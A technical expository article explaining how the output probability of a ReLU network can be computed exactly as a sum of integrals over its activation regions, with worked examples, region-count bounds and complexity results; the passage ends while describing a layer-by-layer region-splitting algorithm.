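# Exact output probabilities of ReLU networks by enumerating linear activation regions

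## The probability as a sum over linear regions

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x) applied to each coordinate separately. The network divides its input space into finitely many pieces with flat sides and acts as a single affine map on each. If the input is random, because a sensor is noisy or because the cases that reach the network vary, the output is also random and has some probability of landing in a given set. For most nonlinear functions this probability can only be approximated, but for a ReLU network it is a finite sum, with one integral of the input density for each piece.

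A safety requirement may limit the probability of a bad output, say to one failure in a million encounters. A yes-or-no verifier cannot check such a limit because it either proves that every input in some set has an acceptable output or produces a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the answer "no", however improbable it is (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024).

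### From an activation pattern to an affine map

Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, write the network layer by layer. With m layers, weight matrices W₁, …, Wₘ and bias vectors b₁, …, bₘ, the computation on an input x is

h₁ = W₁x + b₁

hₗ = Wₗ ReLU(hₗ₋₁) + bₗ, for l = 2, …, m

and the output is f(x) = hₘ. The coordinates of h₁, …, hₘ₋₁ are the values of the hidden neurons just before the ReLU acts on them. A hidden neuron is on if that value is positive and off otherwise. Let zₗ be the vector that has a 1 for every neuron of layer l that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The whole list (z₁, …, zₘ₋₁) is the activation pattern of the input x.

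Once the pattern is known, nothing nonlinear remains. The ReLU multiplies the neurons that are on by one and the others by zero, so it acts as the diagonal matrix diag(zₗ). Substituting this into the layers one after another gives hₗ = Cₗx + dₗ, where

C₁ = W₁ and d₁ = b₁

Cₗ = Wₗ diag(zₗ₋₁) Cₗ₋₁

dₗ = Wₗ diag(zₗ₋₁) dₗ₋₁ + bₗ

All inputs that share the pattern therefore have the output Cₘx + dₘ.

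The same matrices determine which inputs produce the pattern. The i-th neuron of layer l has the value (Cₗx + dₗ)ᵢ, which must be greater than 0 if the neuron is on in the pattern and at most 0 if it is off. (Chaudhari and Moura's lemma stating these conditions has a minus sign in front of d, but their own recursion requires a plus.) This gives one linear inequality per hidden neuron, the same count as in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019). The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, which is the activation region of the pattern. This region may be unbounded, though some authors use "polytope" only for bounded regions. If the inequalities contradict one another, the region is empty and the pattern never occurs.

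Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use induction over the layers to show that the inequalities hold exactly for inputs with the prescribed pattern, even though the matrices Cₗ already assume that pattern. The first layer's values, W₁x + b₁, do not depend on any pattern, so the first layer's inequalities hold exactly when its neurons are in the prescribed states. When they are, C₂x + d₂ is the value of the second layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Every input therefore satisfies the inequalities of its own pattern and no other, so the activation regions cover the input space without overlapping.

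### The sum

Number the non-empty regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and write Aⱼ and cⱼ for the final matrix and vector, Cₘ and dₘ, on the region Rⱼ. Let X be the random input, p its density, and S the output set. Since X lies in exactly one region, the event that f(X) is in S splits into separate events, one per region, and their probabilities add up. Inside Rⱼ the output is AⱼX + cⱼ. Hence

P(f(X) ∈ S) = Σⱼ ∫ p(x) dx,

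where the j-th integral runs over Rⱼ ∩ {x : Aⱼx + cⱼ ∈ S}.

If S is a polytope, defined by My ≤ s for some matrix M and vector s, then the condition on x is MAⱼx ≤ s − Mcⱼ. These inequalities are also linear, so each integral is still over a polytope, and we don't need to invert the network or describe the output distribution first. If S is a finite union of polytopes, we first cut it into polytopes that do not overlap, then add their probabilities.

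Many practical questions fit this form. A classifier that picks the highest score chooses class 1 when y₁ ≥ yₖ for every other class k, and these conditions are linear in the scores. For the distribution function P(f(X) ≤ t), S is the set of all outputs up to t. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) proves the sum formula for that case when the density of X is a polynomial on each of finitely many simplices (a simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). Conference slides by Kofnov and colleagues list the steps in order: intersecting each region with each simplex of the density, cutting the result with the output condition, dividing what is left into simplices, integrating the density over each, and adding the integrals.

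Conditional probabilities need a few sums instead of one. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a network that approves or refuses credit. Their fairness requirement is that the approval rate for disadvantaged people be at least 0.8 times the rate for advantaged people. Each rate is a ratio of two probabilities, so the requirement involves four. Group membership is a category and has no density, so one would compute a separate integral over the remaining inputs for each category and weight it by the category's probability.

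### Two hidden neurons on the unit square

Take two inputs, uniform on the unit square, and the network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

We want the probability that f is at most 1/2. The matrix W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first bias vector is (−1, 0), the output weights are (1, 1) and the output bias is 0. For the pattern (1, 0), where the first neuron is on and the second is off, the recursion gives C₂ = (1, 1) diag(1, 0) W₁ = (1, 1) and d₂ = −1. The network therefore equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 in this region, since the first ReLU passes its input through and the second outputs 0.

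The two neurons switch between active and inactive on the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. These lines are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles, each of area 1/4. The last two columns of the table show the terms of the sum for the uniform density and for a second density discussed below.

| Pattern | Triangle | f on the triangle | P(f ≤ 1/2), uniform density | P(f ≤ 1/2), density 2x₁ |
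|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left | 0 | 4/16 | 1/12 |
| (1, 0) | top | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 3/16 | 5/32 |
| (0, 1) | bottom | x₁ − x₂ | 3/16 | 5/32 |
| (1, 1) | right | 2x₁ − 1 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| Sum | | | 11/16 | 23/48 |

With a uniform density, each integral is an area. On the left triangle f is 0, so the whole triangle contributes its area of 1/4. On the top triangle f rises from 0, along the side shared with the left triangle, to 1 at the corner (1, 1). The part where f exceeds 1/2 is a half-scale copy of the triangle with area 1/16, so the top triangle contributes the remaining 3/16. The bottom triangle also contributes 3/16, with f rising to 1 at (1, 0). On the right triangle f rises from 0 at the centre of the square to 1 along the outer edge, so the part where f is below 1/2 is a half-scale copy, which contributes 1/16. The total is 11/16.

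Nothing about the threshold 1/2 is special. For any t between 0 and 1 the small triangles have the scale 1 − t or t in place of one half, and the distribution function comes out as

P(f ≤ t) = 1/4 + 2 · (1 − (1 − t)²)/4 + t²/4 = 1/4 + t − t²/4.

At t = 0 this equals 1/4. Since f is never negative, a quarter of all inputs produce an output of exactly 0, so the distribution function jumps there. A single value with positive probability is called an atom. Above zero, the output has density 1 − t/2.

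Atoms appear wherever the matrix Aⱼ is zero on a region of positive probability. This happens easily in ReLU networks because all inputs that turn off every neuron in a given layer produce the same output. When there are atoms, the output has no density in the ordinary sense, so a method that computes only a density misses part of the probability. The probability can also depend on whether the output set includes its boundary. For example, P(f ≤ 0) can be 1/4 while P(f < 0) is 0. Kofnov and colleagues have to exclude atoms to show that their bounds converge uniformly to the distribution function.

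A distribution function jumps only at an atom and is flat across a gap between intervals of possible outputs. Chaudhari and Moura plot the output distribution of a small trained network under Gaussian noise and misread the jumps they observe as a sign that the output is confined to separate intervals. With several outputs there are intermediate cases, in which Aⱼ is not zero but flattens a region onto a line or a plane. For these, Chaudhari and Moura use a density defined on the lower-dimensional set.

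Now let the input density be 2x₁ instead of 1, so that inputs near the right edge are more likely. The regions depend only on the network, so only the integrals change. The integral of a linear function over a triangle is the area times the function's value at the centroid, which is the average of the three corners. The left triangle has its centroid at x₁ = 1/6, where the density is 1/3, so it contributes 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12. The whole top triangle has its centroid at x₁ = 1/2, where the density is 1, so its probability is 1/4. The corner to be removed has area 1/16 and its centroid at x₁ = 3/4, where the density is 3/2. Its probability is therefore 3/32, which leaves 5/32 for the top triangle. The bottom triangle also contributes 5/32. The small piece of the right triangle has area 1/16 and its centroid at x₁ = 2/3, where the density is 4/3, so it contributes 1/16 · 4/3 = 1/12.

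The sum is 23/48. This is lower than 11/16, as expected, because the network's output is larger on the right, where the inputs are now concentrated. The atom at zero falls from 1/4 to 1/12. For densities of higher degree, the centroid is no longer enough, but there are exact rules for integrating a polynomial over a simplex.

### A third neuron and a boundary that bends

Adding a third neuron that takes f as input gives the network g(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 1/2). This neuron switches where f = 1/2, which is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3/2 on the top triangle, x₁ = 3/4 on the right one, and x₁ − x₂ = 1/2 on the bottom one. The three segments form one broken line from (1/2, 1) on the upper edge through (3/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 0) on the lower edge. It bends exactly where it crosses the diagonals, which are the boundaries of the first two neurons.

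Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that this holds generally. For all weights outside a set of measure zero, a neuron's boundary follows a single hyperplane inside each region formed by the earlier layers, and can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. They call these boundaries bent hyperplanes. The regions are still convex, because every bend lies on a boundary that already separates regions.

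The broken line splits three of the four triangles in two and does not enter the left one, which makes seven regions. Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight conceivable patterns. The missing pattern has the first two neurons off and the third on, which is impossible because it would require f = 0 and f > 1/2 at once. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, observe the same thing in a toy network with two neurons in its first layer and four in its second, where the pattern (1, 0; 0, 0, 1, 1) never occurs. An algorithm that evaluates the sum therefore has to determine which patterns occur, and their number largely determines how much computation it needs.

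### Activation regions and linear regions

The third neuron is off on four of the seven activation regions, and g is 0 on all four. Together they form a hexagon. A linear region is a maximal connected set on which the network is a single affine map, so g has only four linear regions, which are the hexagon and the three pieces beyond the broken line. The hexagon is the set where f is at most 1/2, so its probability under the uniform density is the 11/16 found above. This is the mass of the atom of g at zero.

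Hanin and Rolnick rightly complain that the literature often conflates linear regions with activation regions. They point out that activation regions can merge when a layer is switched off entirely or when the affine maps on two neighbouring regions happen to coincide. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. One of their examples is a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) for the inputs x and y. It has seven activation regions, of which two are half-lines on the x-axis and five have an area. The definitions based on connected sets give it three linear regions.

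In that example the network equals −y on the whole lower half of the plane and also on a wedge above the positive x-axis. This linear region spans 225 degrees and is not convex, so no single list of linear inequalities describes it. The computation therefore sums over activation regions, which are always convex and whose inequalities the recursion gives directly. Merging them into linear regions first would shorten the sum without changing the total, but it would require working out which regions share a map. The sum would usually be only slightly shorter. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions.

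### Why the boundaries do not count

A neuron whose value is exactly 0 counts as off. This convention assigns every input to one region, and *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) mixes strict and non-strict inequalities for the same purpose. The choice rarely affects the integrals. The points where two regions meet satisfy an equation (Cₗx + dₗ)ᵢ = 0 for some neuron and some pattern. There are finitely many such equations, and each describes a hyperplane, which has no volume, so the integral of a density over it is zero. One can therefore include the boundaries in the regions on both sides, which is convenient for software that expects closed polytopes. Kofnov and colleagues call the resulting polytopes almost disjoint. The half-lines in the example of Stargalla and colleagues contribute nothing to the sum for the same reason.

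The equation describes a hyperplane only if the neuron's value varies with the input, but a neuron can be exactly 0 throughout a region that has volume. In the same example, all biases are zero, and the sixth neuron is 0 wherever the third is off. Inequalities that are strict on both sides, as in the definition that Hanin and Rolnick use, would leave those inputs out of every region, and the sum would be less than the true probability. Inequalities that include equality on both sides would count those inputs twice, once with the neuron on and once with it off. A neuron is 0 throughout such a region with probability zero when weights and biases are drawn from a continuous distribution, but it can happen in networks with zero biases. Treating a neuron as off when its value is 0 avoids both errors in every case.

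The argument also requires the inputs to have a density. If x₁ and x₂ in the two-neuron example are always equal and uniformly distributed along the diagonal of the square, all of the probability lies on a boundary. Each point of the diagonal belongs to two closed triangles, so a sum over closed triangles would give a total of 2. The formula still works if the inputs are written in terms of the one variable that changes. With x₁ = x₂ = t, the network is ReLU(2t − 1), where t has a uniform density on [0, 1], and the formula applies on that interval (the atom at zero now has probability 1/2). Fixed inputs can be removed in the same way, so they don't add to the dimension of the integrals.

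### What "exact" can mean

Papers in this field use the word "exact" in three senses. The strictest is a closed-form value, such as 11/16 or 23/48. A closed form is available when the density is a polynomial on each of finitely many pieces, which is the case Kofnov and colleagues treat. A program that uses floating-point arithmetic still rounds the result.

Other papers use "exact" to describe the formula rather than the computed number. Chaudhari and Moura derive the probability of each activation pattern "exactly" for Gaussian inputs and for mixtures of Gaussians. Their derivation is correct and complete, but its integrals generally have no closed form, so they evaluate them numerically and compare the results with a million random samples. In *StarV*, a verification tool that works with truncated Gaussian inputs, Tran, Choi and colleagues call an analysis exact if it follows every path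 through the network. Their approximate mode discards sets whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. Here too, "exact" refers to the enumeration and not to the accuracy of each Gaussian integral.

The third use of "exact" is for an interval that is guaranteed to contain the probability. The "exact upper and lower bounds" in the title of Kofnov and colleagues' paper are of this kind. They also apply to networks with smooth activation functions, for which the sum formula does not hold. Boetius and colleagues compute intervals with the same guarantee but do not call them exact.

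Dividing the square into four smaller squares of side 1/2 and bounding the two ReLU terms separately on each gives an interval of this sort for the two-neuron network. On each left-hand square, one term is 0 and the other is at most 1/2, so f ≤ 1/2 throughout. On each right-hand square, the bounds show only that f lies between 0 and 3/2, which doesn't determine whether f ≤ 1/2. The probability that f ≤ 1/2 is therefore between 1/2 and 1. These bounds are guaranteed but loose, and whether they suffice depends on the requirement. If outputs above 1/2 are the bad ones, their probability is between 0 and 1/2. This proves that the network meets a limit of 0.6 but not that it meets a limit of 0.4, although it does, since the true probability is 5/16.

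## Why the cost grows: the number of regions and the volume of each

The time to evaluate the sum is roughly the number of regions times the time for one integral. Either factor can grow exponentially while the other stays small. A network with one input and 40 hidden neurons can have a million regions, but each is an interval whose length takes one subtraction to find. A network with a single hidden neuron has at most two regions, but if it has many inputs, no known method quickly computes the regions' exact volumes for all weights.

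### One hidden layer

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on a hyperplane, which is a point when there is one input, a line when there are two and a plane when there are three. The regions of a one-layer network are the pieces into which these hyperplanes cut the input space. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number of pieces for n neurons and d inputs, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1, and the n − 1 earlier ones cut it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part divides one existing piece in two, so

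r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1),

starting from r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1. Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), and the solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

Hyperplanes with randomly drawn coefficients reach this number with probability one, because any d of them meet in exactly one point and no d + 1 share a point. The formula comes from a theorem Zaslavsky published in 1975. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio applied it to ReLU networks in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013).

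With 36 neurons and 2 inputs, the limit is 1 + 36 + 630 = 667 regions, although there are 2³⁶ conceivable activation patterns, about 69 billion. With 50 neurons, the limit is 2,369,936 regions for 5 inputs and 13.4 billion for 10, and with 50 or more inputs all 2⁵⁰ patterns can occur. For a fixed number of inputs d, the limit grows polynomially with the number of neurons n, roughly as nᵈ/d!.

Fixed inputs don't add to the dimension of the input space, so if only two of an image classifier's 784 pixels vary, a hidden layer of 50 neurons produces at most 1,276 regions.

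### Folding in deeper networks

Boundaries in later layers can bend, so the formula applies to a later layer only inside each region of the layers before it. With two inputs, a second layer of 12 neurons divides each region of the first layer into at most r(12, 2) = 79 pieces, and a third layer of 12 divides each of those pieces into at most 79 smaller ones. Three layers of 12 neurons therefore have at most 79³ = 493,039 regions.

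*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) proves by induction over hyperplane arrangements that, whatever the weights, the number of activation patterns is at most of the order width^(d · depth), where depth is the number of hidden layers. In the example this is 12⁶ = 2,985,984, which is not a strict limit because the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

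The layer-by-layer bound assumes that every region can be cut into 79 pieces, which is often impossible. In a region where only one first-layer neuron is on, the second layer depends on a single number, so its 12 boundaries there are parallel lines and make at most 13 pieces. Where no first-layer neuron is on, the later layers are constant and the region stays whole. Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, use this effect to tighten the upper bound for a given trained network. They also account for neurons that stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set under study, since these neurons don't divide any region.

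A lower bound on the maximum comes from a construction by Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. For d inputs and L hidden layers with widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least d, they choose weights for which the number of linear regions is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ · r(n_L, d),

where the brackets mean rounding down. The idea is to fold the input space like a sheet of paper. With 12 neurons and two inputs, the first layer assigns six neurons to each coordinate and folds that coordinate into six equal strips. This makes 6² = 36 squares, all of which the layer maps onto the same unit square. The second layer folds the unit square in the same way, so that 36² = 1,296 squares of the original input space now lie on top of each other. The third layer draws 12 lines across the common square and cuts it into 79 pieces. Unfolding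 copies those pieces into each of the 1,296 squares, for a total of 102,384.

The largest possible count for three layers of 12 is therefore between 102,384 and 493,039. Montúfar and colleagues add that such networks are not isolated cases, because every linear region has positive volume and survives a small enough change to the weights. So a random draw of weights has some chance of producing this many regions, though that chance may be extremely small.

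### Typical counts at random weights and after training

Hanin and Rolnick study the average instead of the maximum. Their theorem concerns the average number of regions that meet a large cube of input space, for random weights and biases. If the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, this average, divided by the volume of the cube, is at most

(T · neurons)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and on how tightly the random biases cluster. The arrangement of neurons in layers matters only through T. A heuristic argument, supported by experiments, gives an average of about neuronsᵈ/d! regions over the whole input space for d inputs. Three layers of 12 neurons with two inputs should have about 36²/2 = 648 regions, nearly the same as a single layer of 36.

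| Three layers of 12 neurons, two inputs | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns | 2³⁶ | 68,719,476,736 |
| Order of the upper bound for any weights | 12⁶ | 2,985,984 |
| Strict upper bound, layer by layer | 79³ | 493,039 |
| Folding construction | 36² · 79 | 102,384 |
| For comparison: maximum for one layer of 36 | r(36, 2) | 667 |
| Average at random weights, heuristic | 36²/2 | about 648 |

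The gap is easiest to explain for a network with one input. A region ends where some neuron's value crosses zero. One neuron can produce many such points only if its value crosses zero repeatedly, which requires either steep slopes or closely coordinated weights and biases. Random weights rarely have either property, and Hanin and Rolnick expect gradient-based training to have difficulty producing them too.

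Their experiments agree with this for small networks. They trained several architectures on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near neurons²/2, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. In a harder test, networks with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise arbitrary labels for random points in the plane, a task for which extra regions are useful. The heuristic predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start. The count rose during training, and more so when there was more to memorise, but it stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value. (When memorisation became too hard, training failed and the count did not rise in the same way.)

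No theorem guarantees this for trained networks, because training could make the slopes steeper and T larger. The MNIST counts also refer to planes. In all 784 dimensions, a network with 96 neurons has fewer neurons than inputs, so the theorem allows up to 2⁹⁶ regions per unit of volume. However, the count in a plane is the relevant one for a probability with two random inputs.

Serra and Ramalingam's method estimates the number of regions for one trained network without listing them. They describe the on-off patterns by linear constraints with one 0–1 variable per neuron, then add random parity constraints, each requiring the number of on neurons in a random subset to be even, or to be odd. Each parity constraint removes about half of the patterns. If some pattern usually remains after r of them are added, the network probably has at least about 2ʳ regions. They report that this is considerably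 faster than exact counting and gives values of a similar order of magnitude. A user could run it first to judge whether an enumeration is likely to finish.

### A million regions and a simple answer

The tent map takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 2x if x is at most 1/2 and to 2 − 2x otherwise. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two neurons are enough to compute it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

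A network with 20 hidden layers of two neurons each can apply T 20 times. Each application folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length, which doubles the number of linear pieces. After 20 layers there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces on [0, 1], each of length 2⁻²⁰, with slopes that alternate between 2²⁰ and −2²⁰. The folding layer of Montúfar and colleagues computes the same map up to scale when it has one input and two neurons.

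If the input X is uniform on [0, 1], then for any t between 0 and 1, T(X) is at most t exactly when X ≤ t/2 or X ≥ 1 − t/2. These two intervals have total length t, so T(X) is also uniform. The same holds after every layer, so the probability that the final output is at most 1/2 is 1/2. Enumeration gives the same answer by adding 1,048,576 terms of 2⁻²¹ each.

The number of regions therefore measures how much work enumeration takes, but finding the probability can take less. The exact symmetry of the tent map is convenient but not essential. It matters more that each layer passes a single number to the next. If we replace every tent with another two-neuron function, which has at most three straight pieces, we can still follow the distribution from layer to layer. A piecewise constant density stays piecewise constant, apart from atoms where a piece is flat. Its jumps can occur only at the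 images of earlier jumps and of the two kinks, so each layer adds at most two. Starting from the two ends of [0, 1], there are at most 42 jumps after 20 layers, even if the network has a million linear pieces. This shortcut fails for most networks because they pass many numbers between layers.

### Two regions and a hard volume

Now take a single hidden neuron and n inputs, independent and uniform on [0, 1]:

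f(x) = ReLU(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − b).

The output is 0 exactly when the weighted sum a·x is at most b, so P(f = 0) is the volume of the part of an n-dimensional cube that lies on one side of a hyperplane. Finding the regions is trivial because there are at most two.

We can assume that all the weights are positive. Replacing xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ turns a negative weight into a positive one and changes b, and an input with weight zero drops out. First ignore the upper limits xᵢ ≤ 1. The points with non-negative coordinates and a·x ≤ b form a simplex of volume bⁿ/(n! a₁⋯aₙ). The part with x₁ > 1 lies outside the cube, and it is a smaller simplex of the same shape with b − a₁ in place of b. Subtracting one such simplex for every input removes the points with two coordinates above 1 twice, so we add those back, and so on. The result is a signed sum over the corners v of the cube, whose coordinates are all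 0 or 1:

P(a·x ≤ b) = 1/(n! a₁⋯aₙ) · Σᵥ (−1)^|v| · max(0, b − a·v)ⁿ,

where |v| is the number of ones in v.

For n = 2, a = (1, 2) and b = 2, the prefactor is 1/4 and the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) contribute 4, −1, 0 and 0, so the probability is 3/4. Geometry gives the same result. The line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1/2) and cuts a triangle with legs 1 and 1/2 off the square, which removes an area of 1/4 and leaves 3/4.

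The sum has 2ⁿ terms, or more than a billion for 30 inputs. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, which is widely believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm. In *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, Daroczy (2020) cites this hardness as the reason the exact volumes of activation regions are infeasible to compute.

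Computing the volume of the cut cube is already hard, and the corner formula shows why. Counting how many subsets of the positive integers a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target t is known to be #P-hard. Let M be an integer larger than the sum of all the aᵢ, and let the neuron have weights aᵢ + M. A subset then has the weight sum sM + t exactly when it contains s numbers that add up to t.

As b varies between two neighbouring integers k and k + 1, the corners with a positive term stay the same, so the volume is a polynomial in b of degree at most n. The coefficient of bⁿ, multiplied by n! and by the product of the weights, equals the number of corners with an even number of ones minus the number with an odd number of ones, counting only corners whose weight sum is at most k. Computing n + 1 exact volumes determines the polynomial and hence this difference. Subtracting the difference for k = sM + t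 − 1 from the one for k = sM + t gives the number of subsets of size s with total t, up to a sign. Repeating this for every s and adding the counts solves the counting problem with about 2n² volumes. A fast exact method for one neuron would therefore give a fast method for every problem that reduces to counting satisfying assignments.

This means that no exact algorithm runs in polynomial time for every number of inputs and all weights, unless the standard conjectures of complexity theory are false. Many special cases are still easy. If all the weights are equal, corners with the same number of ones have equal terms, so the 2ⁿ corners form only n + 1 groups. With 30 whole-number weights from 1 to 127, the corners have at most 3,811 different weight sums. Expanding the product (1 − z^a₁)⋯(1 − z^aₙ) gives the signed number of corners for each sum, so the exact probability takes a fraction of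 a second to compute. The hard cases need weights with many digits, like those that the large number M creates.

Computing the volume of a polytope also takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed, even if the polytope has many faces, because one can divide it into simplices and add their volumes.

### Approximating one polytope or a whole network

Randomised algorithms can estimate the volume of a single convex body to any chosen relative error, with high probability, in polynomial time. Daroczy cites a method based on simulated annealing that takes about d⁴ steps for d inputs, ignoring smaller factors. For images with 784 pixels, this is about 380 billion steps per region. Daroczy considers the method too slow for the high-dimensional tasks on which neural networks do well, especially since a network has many regions.

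No term in the probability sum is negative, so if each term has a relative error of at most 1 per cent, the total does too. For uniform inputs, randomised volume estimation therefore avoids the exponential computation time per region, but it does not reduce the number of regions.

One might hope to estimate the total directly and avoid the regions altogether. A construction by Stargalla and colleagues implies that this is impossible in general, although they use it to study the counting of regions and not probabilities. It starts from a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and m clauses, each of which is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The corners of the unit cube stand for the 2ⁿ possible assignments. For an input x, add up the distance of each coordinate from the nearer of 0 and 1, and call the total D(x). For each clause, a ReLU computes a penalty that is 0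 at the corners that satisfy the clause and 1 at those that don't. For the clause "x₁ or x₂" the penalty is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). If Q(x) is the sum of the penalties, the network computes

ReLU(1/(n + 1) − D(x) − Q(x)).

The network built from a Boolean formula needs two hidden layers. Its output is positive near every corner of the cube that satisfies the formula and zero everywhere else. With uniform inputs on the cube, the probability of a positive output is therefore zero exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error below 100 per cent must distinguish zero from every positive number, so a polynomial-time algorithm with this guarantee would decide whether formulas are satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. Randomised algorithms would not help, under the common assumption that they cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial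 time.

A third hidden layer turns this into an exact count. Stargalla and colleagues take the minimum of the network above and ReLU(δ − D(x)), with δ = 1/((n + 1)(nm + 1)). Now the output is positive on a set of the same shape around every satisfying corner. Inside the cube this set is a simplex of volume δⁿ/n!, so if k assignments satisfy the formula,

P(output > 0) = k · δⁿ/n!.

The single clause "x₁ or x₂" has n = 2, m = 1 and δ = 1/9. Three of the four corners satisfy it, and each is the tip of a triangle of area 1/162, so the probability is 3/162 = 1/54. In general, the number of satisfying corners, k, can be recovered from the exact probability, so computing that probability is #P-hard for networks with three hidden layers and uniform inputs.

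These probabilities can be far smaller than any specified in a safety requirement. With 20 variables and 80 clauses, they are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An estimate of zero is then accurate to a hundred decimal places but doesn't show whether the formula has a solution. The result on approximation therefore does not rule out estimating the probability with a small absolute error, as sampling does.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, had earlier proved a similar result for inputs on a finite grid. They show that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, which means that the problem is #P-hard and belongs to the class of counting problems #P. Deciding whether at least one violation exists was already known to be NP-complete, but that does not automatically make counting the violations #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues extend the result to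 counting by observing that the existing proof matches each satisfying assignment of a formula with exactly one violating input.

Dividing the count by the number of grid points gives a probability under a uniform distribution. In the paper's small example with two inputs, the grid has 101 points in each direction, and 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points (87.7 per cent) violate the property. The paper's theorem rules out a polynomial-time method that counts violations exactly for every network. It does not rule out bounds that hold with a chosen probability, and the paper proposes an algorithm for these.

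### Counting the regions themselves

Finding out in advance how many terms the sum will have is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting the linear regions exactly is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region that they compare.

Counting regions is #P-hard even when every weight is 0, 1 or −1, unlike the cut-cube problem, which small weights make easy. The proof builds a network from a graph, with one input for each point and, for each line between two points, a neuron that computes the difference of their inputs. Each region is then determined by which end of every line has the larger value. For a triangle, the neurons are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, which gives eight conceivable patterns. Two are contradictory, such as x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₃ but x₁ ≤ x₃. The other six correspond to the six possible orders of three numbers.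 For a general graph, the regions correspond to the ways of drawing an arrow on every line without creating a closed loop of arrows, and counting these is #P-hard.

The formula r(n, d) is consistent with this, because it gives the exact count only for hyperplanes in general position and an upper bound otherwise. Here many hyperplanes intersect in the same lower-dimensional sets, and the count depends on how they intersect.

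Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region. With three or more hidden layers, approximating the number of regions is also NP-hard, even if the estimate is allowed to be too low by a factor of almost 2ᵈ + 1, where d is the number of inputs. Their construction turns a Boolean formula into a network that has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ᵈ + 1 regions if it has one.

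These two results hold for the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes, but not for activation regions, which are the regions the probability sum runs over. Deciding whether there is more than one activation region is trivial, because there is whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. Counting activation regions exactly is still hard. For networks with one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within a polynomial factor.

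Counting the activation regions takes little memory. An algorithm can go through all the conceivable patterns one by one, test each with a few linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints) and keep only a running total. But the time grows as 2 to the power of the number of neurons. At an optimistic million patterns per second, 36 neurons would take 19 hours and 50 neurons about 36 years. Algorithms that list only the patterns that occur avoid most of this work when the network has few inputs.

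All of these hardness results allow the number of inputs to grow. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the layer-by-layer bound on the number of regions is polynomial in the width, and each volume takes polynomial time to compute. The whole sum then takes polynomial time for uniform inputs, though the power may be high. With two inputs and three layers, doubling the width from 12 to 24 raises this bound from 493,039 regions to 27,270,901. The typical number of regions at random weights rises only from about 648 to about 2,592.

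## Algorithms that list the regions

Testing every conceivable activation pattern becomes too slow as networks grow, so practical algorithms search only for the patterns that occur. Stargalla and colleagues cite fourteen published algorithms that list or count regions.

The main approaches are layer-by-layer splitting, neighbour walks and edge subdivision. The first two store activation patterns and rely on linear programs, which take polynomial time to solve. Edge subdivision stores the corners of the regions and the edges joining those corners, and needs no linear programs.

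### Splitting layer by layer

The algorithm starts with a polytope that contains all the inputs of interest, such as the unit square. It takes the neurons one at a time, checks whether the neuron's boundary cuts each current polytope, and replaces any polytope that is cut with the two pieces. For a neuron in a later layer, it first computes the affine map on each piece from that piece's activation pattern. The pieces left after the last neuron are the activation regions.

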